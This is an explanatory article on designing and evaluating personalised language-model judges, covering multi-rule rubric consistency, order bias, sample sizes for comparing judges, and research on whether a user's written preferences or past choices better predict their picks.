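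More capable judges have had similar trouble. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models of that year judged whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's published rules, and each pair of models agreed on only 68–77% of the answers. The researchers traced most of the conflicts they examined to different interpretations rather than oversights.

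### The rest of the list changes the reading

A judge may also apply a principle differently when it has to apply others at the same time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six current models judge 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification. Each model first judged every rule in a separate call, then the complete list in one call.

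The rate of violations changed significantly between the two settings for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the model, and the model was nearly always more lenient when it saw the whole list. "Be concise and conversational" was among the rules with the largest shifts, so a judge might apply Ben's preference for short answers less strictly when it is listed with other principles.

Liao and colleagues also measured whether the verdict on the list as a whole matched the separate verdicts. They scored a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and compliance as 0, and called the judge inconsistent on a conversation s if

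Y_C(s) ≠ max(Y₁(s), …, Y_K(s)).

Y_C is the verdict on the whole list, and Y₁ to Y_K are the verdicts on its K rules. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules and 40–80% when it had all 57.

Part of that growth follows from the definition, because one mistaken "violation" among the separate verdicts is enough to create a mismatch. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of compliant answers on each rule independently, it would flag at least one of 57 rules about 44% of the time. The definition also treats every rule as absolute, whereas Ben would accept a long answer if the length was useful. The shifts on individual rules don't depend on this definition, so they are the stronger evidence.

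Making the judge go through the list rule by rule reduced inconsistency in three of the six models but increased it in two. Rewriting the rules helped more. With two revised lists that stated an order of precedence and exemptions, 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% went the other way. The tests of revised lists used only one model, Gemma-4-31B, which had to identify violations rather than choose the better of two answers.

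### Writing criteria that a judge can check

Current guidance on rubrics fits these findings. A prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) asks for criteria that each test one thing, make sense on their own and have a yes-or-no answer. It rules out vague, overlapping or compound criteria. "Contains at least one subject line that Ben could copy" meets these requirements, but "Clear and well illustrated" doesn't, because an answer can be clear without illustrations.

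The judge also needs instructions for applying each criterion. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tells the model to judge only what the criterion covers, ignore the answer's other faults, and interpret words like "only", "at least" and "every" exactly. For example, an answer of exactly 60 words meets "at most 60 words" but not "under 60 words".

Some criteria don't need a model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check criteria with a definite target and keeps the model judge for those that require understanding language. A program can count Ben's words without error, but the model judge is still needed to recognise flattery.

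Once each criterion has a pass or a fail for each answer, a short written procedure can replace the hidden executor:

1. If exactly one answer praises Ben or his question, pick the other one.
2. If Ben asked for a fact or for instructions and exactly one answer has at most 60 words, pick it.
3. If exactly one answer contains an example he could copy, pick it.
4. Otherwise, report a tie.

For the email to the landlord, line 1 doesn't decide between A and B, and line 2 picks B. If Ben swaps lines 2 and 3, the verdict becomes A. So the builder has to ask him which order he wants, preferably by showing him this pair, because "which matters more, length or examples?" is hard to answer in the abstract.

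A strict order also has a drawback, because a 60-word answer with no example would beat an excellent 61-word one. Weights would allow a trade-off, but Ben would struggle to set them himself. An exception, such as "allow 100 words if the answer includes an example", is easier to write and covers the case he is most likely to care about.

### Testing the procedure before using it

The builder can start by testing each principle alone. Ben marks a handful of answers as passing or failing, including some near the boundary, and the judge marks the same answers in separate calls. If the judge fails an answer for flattery because it says "good luck with the move", the wording needs to be narrower. The builder can then run the same answers with the full list in the prompt to check for the kind of leniency Liao and colleagues found.

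A model judge that compares two answers should see each pair twice, with the order swapped. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times, the verdict should be a tie. *Open Problems* included both orders in its data for this reason. An executor that gives ties to answer A needs the same check, even if it contains no model.

*PReMISE* adds other checks: repeating the judgment to see how often the winner changes, rewording the rubric without changing its meaning, and comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the rubric. The last matters most for Ben because it shows whether his principles help the judge predict his held-out choices.

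A second model can then judge the same pairs. Where the two models disagree, the builder should look for a word they interpreted differently and ask Ben which meaning he intended. This is slower than letting a model rewrite the disputed criteria until the judges agree, but agreement between judges can be misleading.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested that shortcut with five current judges. Without using any human labels, they identified the criteria on which the judges disagreed most and had another model clarify them. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Clarifying an equal number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the procedure had found the right criteria to edit. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not improve (a change of −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037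 to 0.021). On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, the edits produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement.

A clarified criterion can thus lead every judge to misread it in the same way. If both of Ben's judges decide that "no flattery" forbids encouragement, they will agree on every pair that contains encouragement, and the builder will discover the mistake only by showing Ben one of those pairs.

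## Testing both judges on the same person's later choices

A builder can test whether Ana's written instruction or her earlier choices guide a judge better by giving both judges the same new pairs of answers and counting how often each picks the answer she picked. The count is easy to misread because a judge can predict Ana's choices fairly well without having learned anything about her, and the two judges will probably differ by only a few percentage points.

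### Setting up the test

The builder should hold out whole conversations rather than single pairs. Suppose Ana rated four answers to one request 80, 55, 40 and 20. If the judge's examples show that she prefers the first answer to the second and the second to the third, the judge can infer that she prefers the first to the third. If that last pair were held out for testing, the judge could get it right without having learned her tastes.

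The held-out conversations should also be Ana's most recent ones, since a judge in use always has to predict later choices from earlier ones. Ana should finish writing her instruction before she sees the test pairs, because any wording she changes afterward may just describe those pairs. The builder also has to settle the prompts and the number of examples beforehand, using other pairs.

Both judges should run on the same language model with the same prompt, apart from the information about Ana. The builder then needs some comparisons:

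- The same model with no information about Ana shows how far its general taste gets it.
- A pooled baseline, trained on many other people's choices, shows how much of Ana's behaviour is common to most users.
- The same model with another user's statement, or another user's choices, shows whether it matters that the information is Ana's.

Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

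| Judge | Held-out pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| No user information | 62% |
| Another user's statement | 64% |
| Ana's statement | 65% |
| Ana's choices | 66% |
| Pooled baseline | 67% |

Ana's statement seems to add 3 points, but a stranger's statement adds 2, perhaps because any statement prompts the model to check for accuracy and clarity. Only the remaining point comes from her own wishes. Using her choices works slightly better than using her statement, but the pooled baseline, which uses no information about her, beats both.

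No judge will match all of Ana's choices, because she won't always choose the same way twice. The builder can show her some pairs again a few weeks later and measure how often she repeats her choice. This rate is a useful but rough estimate of the highest score a judge could reach. Suppose she has a stable preference on every pair but picks the other answer 10% of the time by accident. She would repeat her choice on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, while a judge that always picked the answer she prefers would match 90% of her choices.

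### How many pairs the comparison needs

When two judges give the same verdict on a pair, they are both right or both wrong. Only the pairs they disagree on affect the difference between them. Let d be the share of pairs on which they disagree and δ the difference in their accuracy. With n independent pairs, the standard error of that difference is

√((d − δ²) / n).

Suppose the judges disagree on 20% of pairs and differ by 3 points in accuracy. For a standard error of 1.5 points, half the difference, the builder needs

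n = (0.20 − 0.03²) / 0.015² ≈ 885 pairs.

The 95% interval would then run from about 0.1 to 5.9 points, which barely excludes zero. If the true difference is 3 points, a test with 885 pairs will detect it only about half the time. The builder would need about 1,740 pairs to detect it 80% of the time.

The test would need even more pairs if each judge were scored on a separate set. With accuracies of 62% and 65%, each set would need about 2,060 pairs to give the same standard error.

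Ana can't reasonably supply 885 test pairs, which would take her almost 15 hours at a minute each. With 60 pairs, the standard error would be 5.8 points, so only a difference of more than 11 points could be distinguished from chance. A builder can therefore rarely prove which source works better for Ana. Testing many people is more realistic and shows which source works better on average.

These figures also assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same conversation are not. If the difference between the judges' results correlates at 0.3 across pairs in the same conversation, six pairs give as much information as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 independent pairs. The builder would then need about 2,210 pairs, from roughly 60 people with six conversations each. One person's conversations probably also resemble each other, which would raise the number further.

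### A prediction contest on PRISM

In their working paper, Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the 1,309 PRISM participants who had at least four conversations. The test compares statements and choices from the same people, but the predictions come from statistical models, so no language model reads the answers or the statements as a judge would.

Their pooled baseline predicts how highly a participant will rate an answer. It uses measurable properties such as length, lists, refusal phrases and similarity to the request, as well as which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. The baseline learns one weight for each property from other participants and applies it to everyone. For each pair of opening answers in a held-out conversation, the program checks whether the answer with the higher predicted rating is the one the participant rated higher. It then averages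 the participants' shares of correct pairs.

The pooled baseline ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The researchers then added one kind of personal information at a time. For instance, a participant's importance ratings could change the weights, so someone who rated creativity highly might get a larger weight on varied vocabulary.

| Change to the pooled baseline | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
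|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings adjust the feature weights | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Similarity to the participant's own description of a good AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Requests and remarks from the participant's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Reasons the participant gave for other choices | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Individual feature weights, learned from other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
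| Individual liking for particular models, learned from other ratings | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The gain from people's concrete remarks was 0.13 points, or about one more correct verdict in 770 pairs, and it may be due to chance. The researchers didn't adjust the intervals for their 12 comparisons. If 12 independent comparisons had no real effect, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one interval would lie entirely above zero.

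A few people may still have benefited more than the average. The program searched participants' written feedback for remarks such as "too long". It found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, and it missed about four in five of the requests that a human reader identified. Predictions stayed the same for participants with no detected remarks. A language model might find more usable information in the feedback.

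The importance ratings probably reduced accuracy because they added many weights for the model to estimate but little information, so the model fitted noise. When Chen and colleagues instead used the ratings to favour models that other participants considered strong on the attributes a person valued, accuracy rose by only 0.02 points.

The results were also close when they directly compared observing people with asking them. They compared two sources based on past ratings with three ways of using the importance ratings, and only one of the six comparisons showed a clear difference. In that comparison, a person's liking for particular models predicted better than the importance ratings by 0.36 points, mainly because the importance ratings had made predictions worse.

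Using the better pooled model helped far more than adding any personal information. The model uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. About 0.35 points of its gain came from training on pairs instead of separate ratings, and the other 0.76 came from the trees being able to represent more complicated patterns. Without the pooled baseline in the comparison, a builder who made such an improvement while personalising a judge might credit it to the personal information.

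However, this test puts written statements at a disadvantage. The program applied a participant's description of a good AI by measuring how similar each answer was to it in meaning. This makes little sense for an instruction such as "keep it short", because shortening an answer doesn't bring its meaning closer to those words. We can therefore learn little from the result about how well a model judge could apply the same statement.

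### Why individual weights added nothing

People in PRISM seem to differ in what they reward. Chen and colleagues fitted a model that separates lasting differences between people from differences between one person's conversations. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, in units that adjust for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers when the other measured properties are equal. Identifying those people would help a judge.

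The data don't identify each person's feature weights. The researchers randomly split each participant's conversations in half, estimated the weights separately in each half, and checked whether people with a high weight in one half also had a high weight in the other. The correlation, averaged over the 12 features, was 0.021. If half of someone's conversations suggest that they like long answers more than most people do, the other half are almost as likely to suggest that they like them less.

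This is consistent with the finding that people differ, because the test would give a very low correlation whether or not they had lasting differences. The researchers simulated participants whose lasting differences were as large as the estimated ones and who had as few conversations as the real participants. The correlation between the two halves was still only 0.044 for length. When the simulated participants had no lasting differences, the correlations stayed within 0.004 of zero.

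A split-half correlation r also shows how much noise there is. The ratio of noise to real differences in each half is

√((1 − r) / r),

which is about 4.7 for r = 0.044. The error in a weight estimated from three conversations is therefore nearly five times as large as the typical difference between people.

A careful predictor therefore stays close to the average person's weight. The reliability of a weight estimated from all six of an individual's conversations is 2r / (1 + r), or about 8%, so the predictor should move only 8% of the way from the average to that estimate. Its verdicts are then almost the same as the pooled baseline's, which explains a change of −0.02 points.

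By the same arithmetic, an estimate would need about 65 conversations like those in PRISM to reach a reliability of 50%. More pairs from the same few conversations would help less, because the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as between people. For example, Ana may want a long explanation of limescale and a short answer about train times, and a builder who has seen only the first request would overestimate how much she likes long answers.

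In forward-only tests, where the predictor could use only earlier conversations, accuracy did not clearly rise as people's histories grew, though the histories were short. Among people with five or more earlier conversations, adding information about which models they tended to like changed accuracy by 0.32 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.79.

The individual weights did make the predicted ratings slightly more accurate, but they didn't change the order of the answers. If Ana rates two answers 80 and 50, a prediction of 75 and 55 is closer than one of 70 and 60, though both put the same answer first. The added accuracy might help a builder who wants to know how much she will like an answer, but it doesn't help the builder choose between two answers.

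The evidence for lasting differences depends on the fitted model, and a method with fewer assumptions couldn't confirm them for length. For a builder with six conversations per person, the practical result is the same whether or not the differences last.

People's reported reasons were much more consistent. The importance they gave to an attribute when explaining their choices correlated at 0.55–0.76 between the two halves of each participant's conversations. But those reasons did not improve predictions, so a consistent account of one's own preferences isn't necessarily useful to a judge.

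### Both sources with the same language model

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to Ana's two judges. It had a language model predict readers' choices using either what those readers had said about their tastes or what the model could learn from their choices.

The 60 readers first answered a survey about how much they read, why, which genres they enjoyed, and how important they found qualities such as rich characters or an original style. Each then compared 100 pairs of excerpts of about 150 words. Most excerpts came from fiction and poetry by human writers, and language models wrote some. The researchers tested each judge on ten of a reader's pairs at a time and used the other 90 as that reader's history. They didn't reserve the latest choices for the test.

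The judge was OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers used Ryan and colleagues' method to turn a reader's 90 choices into a written profile.

| What o4-mini saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Survey answers and demographics | 61.4% |
| Profile written from 90 choices | 61.4% |
| Profile, survey answers and demographics | 61.3% |
| Five random choices as examples | 56.5% |
| Five random choices, survey answers and demographics | 59.2% |

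The margins of error for the first three rows are 1.4–1.8 points, so this study found no clear difference in performance between the two sources. Readers can finish the survey much faster than 90 comparisons. Combining the sources didn't help, and a handful of random examples made the judge worse than it was with the survey alone.

How much either source contributed is harder to say, because the study has no score for o4-mini predicting individual choices with no information about the reader. It did test o4-mini that way on majority verdicts, where it did about as well as a trained model that scored 67.7%. A rough calculation can fill the gap. The three readers who judged each pair agreed only slightly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If one ignores "unsure" answers, this means that a reader sided with the majority on about 79% of pairs. A judge that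 matches 67.7% of majority verdicts would then match about

0.677 × 0.79 + 0.323 × 0.21 ≈ 60%

of an individual's choices. Both personal judges may therefore have gained little more than a point from knowing the reader.

Chung and colleagues report a much higher figure, 75.8%, for a smaller language model trained on each reader's choices. This figure isn't good evidence that choices work better than written preferences, because they tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the round with the best test accuracy, and each test had only ten pairs. If ten judges guessed at random on ten pairs, the best would get about 74% right on average. Successive rounds of training are more alike than ten independent guessers, so picking the best round probably raised the figure by less than that, but the true accuracy could still be far below 75.8%.

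A simpler model whose result wasn't selected this way, a logistic regression on numerical representations of the excerpts, scored about 62% from the same 90 choices. That is close to o4-mini's score with either source.

The researchers also trained a network to predict a reader's regression weights from the survey and demographics. For readers who weren't in its training data, its predictions were right 63.4% of the time. This accuracy may not be evidence for the value of stated preferences, because the method starts with weights that are the same for everyone and adds a small adjustment for the individual. Without a test of the shared weights alone, it isn't clear whether the adjustment helped.

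The survey is also quite different from a personal constitution. An answer such as "I read crime novels to relax" describes a reader's habits, so the judge must infer which of two excerpts about other subjects the reader would like. A statement such as "I stop reading when nobody speaks for a page" might guide the judge better, but the multiple-choice questions gave readers little opportunity to write one.

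### Assistants tuned to individual choices

In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested whether personal information helps a model write answers that the person prefers. The 530 participants each had up to four conversations, in which they talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which. One model was trained on the participant's own PRISM ratings with P-DPO, which stores each user's preferences as a set of vectors. Another was trained on everyone's ratings together. The third was a base model with no PRISM training, and the fourth had a prompt that described the participant.

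| Model | Favourite opening answer | Average rating compared with the base model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on individual choices | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | |
| Prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The model tuned on pooled choices achieved about three-quarters of the individually tuned model's gain in ratings, and the remaining 1.5-point difference was statistically significant. For opening answers, the difference between the two tuned models narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. After a full conversation, neither model was clearly more likely to be ranked first. So individual choices may have helped a little, but most of the benefit came from learning what PRISM users like in general. This fits the prediction contest, where a better pooled model also improved predictions much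 more than personal information did.

In the study in the last row, the researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of prompt. Some prompts held only demographic information. Others added a profile in which GPT-4o had summarised the person's demographics, their own description of how an AI should behave, and their past conversations and choices. No model received only the person's own words, so the result does not show that written preferences failed.

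The kind of prompt also seems to have mattered. Models given the demographic prompts had an average rating of 52, while those given the summaries had 59, about the same as the base model. A person's age and job may have led the model to make unhelpful assumptions.

Length also explains part of the result. The prompted models' opening answers averaged 262 characters, against 355 for the tuned models, and a participant's odds of choosing an answer were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters. The difference in length alone would therefore multiply the odds by about 1.5, compared with the observed ratio of about 1.8 between the individually tuned and prompted models. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models no longer did significantly worse than the base model in people's choices and rankings, while the individually tuned model kept an advantage.

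The models were small, too. The tuned and base models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the prompted ones had 8 or 70 billion. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with leading models, which follow instructions more reliably.

The experiment compares assistants rather than judges. An assistant can win by writing longer or more specific answers, which many people like. But to choose between two answers that are both long and specific, a judge needs to know something else about the user.

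### A model judge with the user's own words

Kirk and colleagues also tested judges in the same experiment. They gave GPT-4o a participant's demographics and the participant's own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour and of their values. GPT-4o then read the four conversations from one of that person's trials and ranked the models.

GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite in 40.1% of the 1,855 trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers used participants' own consistency as a ceiling. In 68.8% of trials, the model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first. GPT-4o therefore covered about a third of the distance between guessing and that ceiling.

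Participants gave the ratings and rankings in the same session, so the ceiling measures how well two ways of asking agree. To test judges on Ana's later choices, a builder would need to know how often people make the same choice weeks apart. That figure might be lower, because people would have time to change their minds or forget their reasons.

The researchers measured agreement between whole rankings with Kendall's τ, which can be converted to a figure that is easier to compare with pairwise accuracy. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, so a ranking with no ties orders (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs correctly. GPT-4o's average τ of 0.22 corresponds to 61% of pairs, and the participants' own average of 0.57 corresponds to just under 79%.

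The judge would have achieved some of the 61% without any personal information. It saw the personal profile in both of the study's main simulations, so the results don't show how much the profile added. A rule that always picked the individually tuned model would have found people's favourite opening answer in 31.8% of trials, which is a higher baseline than 25%.

GPT-4o also tended strongly to favour the conversation it read first. It ranked the model from that conversation best in 33.8% of trials and the model from the last conversation best in only 15.0%, although the order was random. Participants' own first choices were spread much more evenly across screen positions. Judging each trial in several orders and averaging the results would probably have improved GPT-4o's accuracy, and newer judges might do better anyway.

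The task was harder when GPT-4o had to play the participant and hold its own conversations with the models before ranking them. It found the participant's favourite in only 32.3% of trials and ranked the first model best in 44.9%. A judge for Ana would usually see the answers she is choosing between, so the easier task is the relevant one for her.

The judge's results looked much better when averaged over everyone. The overall strengths it assigned to the four models had a correlation of 0.99 with those the participants assigned. But it ranked the model tuned on pooled choices above the individually tuned one, and the participants ranked them the other way round. A builder who used this judge to decide whether personal tuning was worth the trouble would have got the wrong answer.

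### Demographics, personas and stated criteria

Earlier work often gave judges a demographic profile. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong et al., 2024) supplied a widely used prompt for this. Kirk and colleagues cite it as evidence that simulated judges agree less well with people when judging for individuals. Models from that time are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as the origin of a baseline.

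Ryan and colleagues included this prompt in PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark on which they tested their personas. Their sample from PRISM is much larger than the one from Chatbot Arena and gives a clearer picture of what helps a judge. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the results were:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| No user information | 54.4% |
| Demographics | 53.9% |
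| Facts learned from earlier conversations | 54.2% |
| Persona written from past choices | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices as examples | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.0% |

The margins are about 1.2 points. Examples added more than 3 points, while the persona added nothing, alone or alongside the examples. In *LiteraryTaste*, by contrast, a written profile worked better than five examples. The results may differ because Chung and colleagues drew their examples at random for this comparison, while Ryan and colleagues kept those that had best predicted the person's other choices.

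Demographics raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the benchmark, from 51.7% to 55.0%, but made no clear difference to the 70B model. A builder who tests only a weak judge may therefore conclude that personal details are valuable, even if they wouldn't clearly help a stronger judge.

All these figures are low partly because the benchmark contains only pairs on which several model judges had disagreed, which leaves out most of the easy cases. An accuracy of 57.8% here could be better than 65.8% on ordinary PRISM pairs, so it makes sense to compare judges only within the benchmark. None of the prompts in this comparison uses participants' own statements, so we can't tell from it whether Ana's words would have worked better than the examples.

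The judge in *P-GenRM* reads both some of a user's past choices and, where available, criteria the user has stated, such as a preferred tone. It then infers a persona for the current situation, writes weighted criteria and scores each answer. The paper concludes from a preliminary experiment that a persona inferred from past choices is a good starting point and that the user's stated criteria make the verdicts more accurate.

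That is encouraging for written preferences, but the way the final system uses them makes their contribution hard to isolate. During training, the judge has to infer the user's criteria from a limited number of past choices. It earns one reward for the correct verdict and another for reasoning that covers the criteria, which may come from the user or be synthetic. The aim is a judge that can later work without stated criteria. If a model wrote the synthetic criteria after seeing the user's choices, they would provide no evidence of what the user wants beyond those choices.

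The paper reports an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on personal-judge benchmarks, and a further gain of about 3% from scoring each answer several times. The judge scores the answer under several interpretations of the user's tastes and again under the preferences of similar users, then adds the two averages, so the similar users together count as much as the user. If three interpretations of Ana's tastes give an answer 7, 8 and 6 points, and three similar users' preferences give it 5, 4 and 6, the total is 7 + 5 = 12. To measure what Ana's written criteria contribute, a builder would have to leave out the similar users' scores and run the same judge with her criteria alone, her choices alone, and both.

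## Finding out why statements and choices disagree

Ana asked for short answers and then chose the longer one in seven of ten pairs. A builder who knows why can tell whether to correct Ana's instruction, the way the judge measures length, or the set of pairs she saw. Four explanations are plausible, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | How it would apply to Ana | Evidence that would support it |
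|---|---|---|
| Limited insight | Long answers attract her and she doesn't realise it | She chooses consistently and means the same by "short" as the builder, but still misreports how length affects her |
| The word doesn't match the measure | By "short" she means "no padding", while the builder counts words | Her statement fits her choices once the builder measures what she meant |
| Context | She wants short instructions and long explanations | Her choices differ between kinds of request but agree within each kind |
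| Noise, or a preference formed on the spot | She has no settled view on length and reacts to whatever stands out | She chooses differently when she sees the same pair again, or when its order or wording changes |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. Limited insight is the hardest to establish because the builder must first rule out the other three.

### Qualities that readers infer from cues

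Psychologists have long studied such disagreements with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. It assumes that people often can't observe the quality they care about and have to infer it from cues. For example, a reader who knows no chemistry can't see directly whether an answer about limescale is informative, but may infer that it is from its length, its numbers and its list of steps. The reader will say "I like informative answers", while a statistician who analyses the reader's ratings will find a weight on length, and both may be describing the same preference.

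To find a person's weights, researchers collect many of their judgments and fit

Y = b₁X₁ + … + b_kX_k + e.

Y is the person's judgment of an item, X₁ to X_k are the cues, b₁ to b_k are the weights that best reproduce the judgments, and e is the part of the judgment that the weights don't reproduce. The researchers then ask the person how much each cue mattered. The closer the reported weights are to the fitted ones, the more self-insight the person has.

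Chen and colleagues summarise the classic findings. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded in 1971 that the weights people say they give to different factors only partly match the weights fitted to their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with theories about what should have mattered. These explanations can be correct, but they are wrong when the real influence isn't obvious. An answer's length could easily be such an influence, since few people would name it as a reason to trust the answer.

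Statements and judgments can also disagree because people apply their own weights inconsistently. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model studies of 259 judgment tasks (249 in the 2008 published version). Consistency, measured as the correlation between a person's judgments and the best-fitting weighted sum of the cues, averaged 0.80. These studies compare people's judgments with actual outcomes, such as whether a job candidate succeeds, so they don't test self-insight.

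Suppose Ana's consistency is 0.80 and she reports her weights perfectly. If her judgments and the weighted sums follow a joint normal distribution, the weights she reports will order

½ + arcsin(0.80)/π ≈ 80%

of pairs as her judgments do. In the remaining 20%, her statement and her choice would conflict even though she had described herself correctly.

Some of that 20% would be error, and some would come from cues that the researchers hadn't measured. Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest that error matters more, at least for judgments with a right answer. They estimate that the weighted sums fitted to people's judgments would correlate at 0.64 with the outcomes, compared with 0.55 for the judgments themselves. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* reports that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error, so these averages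 are approximate.

### People who reported their weights accurately

Market researchers also have to decide whether to ask buyers how much each product attribute matters or estimate the weights from their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did both with the same people in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, and found much more self-insight than the older literature suggests.

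The researchers recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. For the homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they put on each attribute and how they combined the attributes to choose. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the results with these reports.

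| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Participants who correctly reported their whole method of choosing (17% by guessing) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

In another study, 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for homes. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

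Morris and colleagues also paid outside observers to study a participant's choices and report that participant's weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Participants therefore knew something about themselves that an observer couldn't easily work out from their choices. The observers had much the same evidence as a model judge with 100 past choices in its prompt. This is a reason to ask Ana about her preferences as well as infer them from her choices, though a model may be better than a person at inferring weights.

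The older studies may have underestimated self-insight because they assumed that everyone decides by adding up weighted attributes. In these studies, only 40% of participants seemed to do so. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. A person who correctly reports a shortcut looks mistaken to a researcher who fits a weighted-sum model to their choices.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes than about which ones mattered. If the same is true of Ana, she may write a good list of principles but be unable to say what she does when two of them conflict.

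People's accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about introspection didn't predict who would be accurate, so a builder can't tell how much to trust Ana's account by asking whether she knows herself well.

These studies made self-insight easier than it is in conversations with an AI system. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose and asked them about it right afterward. More importantly, the screen named each attribute, so a participant who said "kitchen quality matters to me" was using the same information as the model that estimated the weight on kitchen quality. An AI answer doesn't come with a score for how informative it is, so the person and the builder may measure informativeness differently. The studies also compare two sets of weights, which doesn't directly measure how many new choices the reported weights would predict.

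### What PRISM participants rewarded

Chen and colleagues examined this problem of measurement with the PRISM data, separately from their prediction contest. They first estimated which features of an answer went with higher ratings:

s = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + μ + π + ε.

Here s is a participant's rating of an opening answer and x₁ to x₁₂ are features of its text. The term μ accounts for which model wrote the answer, π accounts for the answer's position on the screen, and ε is the error. All answers in a conversation share the same α, so the weights β depend only on comparisons between answers to the same request.

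Seven of the features were meant to match attributes from the survey. For "factual and informative", for example, the program counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length. The table shows some of the weights from 29,347 answers.

| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the request | +3.69 |
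| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off endings | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length had the largest association with ratings, but this doesn't prove that participants liked length for its own sake, because longer answers may have contained more of what they wanted. Length's weight was 1.84 in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model. Other differences between the opening answers may therefore explain some of the larger figure.

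The researchers then tested whether people who gave an attribute high priority also rewarded it more. Most participants rated nearly everything as important (helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89), so the researchers subtracted each person's own average from their ratings and divided by that person's standard deviation. The resulting score S shows how an attribute ranks among that person's priorities. They let the weight on attribute k vary with it:

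weight = βₖ + γₖS.

If γₖ is positive, people who say they care more about the attribute also reward it more in their ratings. If it is zero, their stated priorities don't help predict this weight.

The answer depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. The table illustrates their three measures with factuality, but its figures are averages of γ over all seven attributes, from a model that included the three measures together.

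| Measure, with factuality as the example | Average γ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure: numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Combination of all 12 text features, weighted by how well they predict how factual an answer seems | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Profile of the model that wrote the answer: how factual other participants found its answers | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The second and third measures use the scores participants gave their preferred opening answers on each attribute. The researchers calculated these measures from half of the participants and applied them to the other half.

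The profiles suggest that people have some idea what they reward, although the text measures alone might lead one to conclude that they have none. Participants who ranked factuality high tended to favour models that other people found factual.

The text measures probably failed because they didn't capture what participants meant. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no association with how factual an answer seemed to the person who chose it (a standardised coefficient of 0.01). Length had a stronger association (0.09), and lists were associated with how helpful an answer seemed (0.07). A builder who tests "be informative" by counting numbers could therefore wrongly conclude that Ana doesn't mean what she wrote.

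Two checks suggest that the profile result reflects specific attributes. When the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average γ was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairings. They also removed general quality from the profiles, because models that people found factual also tended to seem better in other ways, such as being helpful and fluent. The average γ then fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero.

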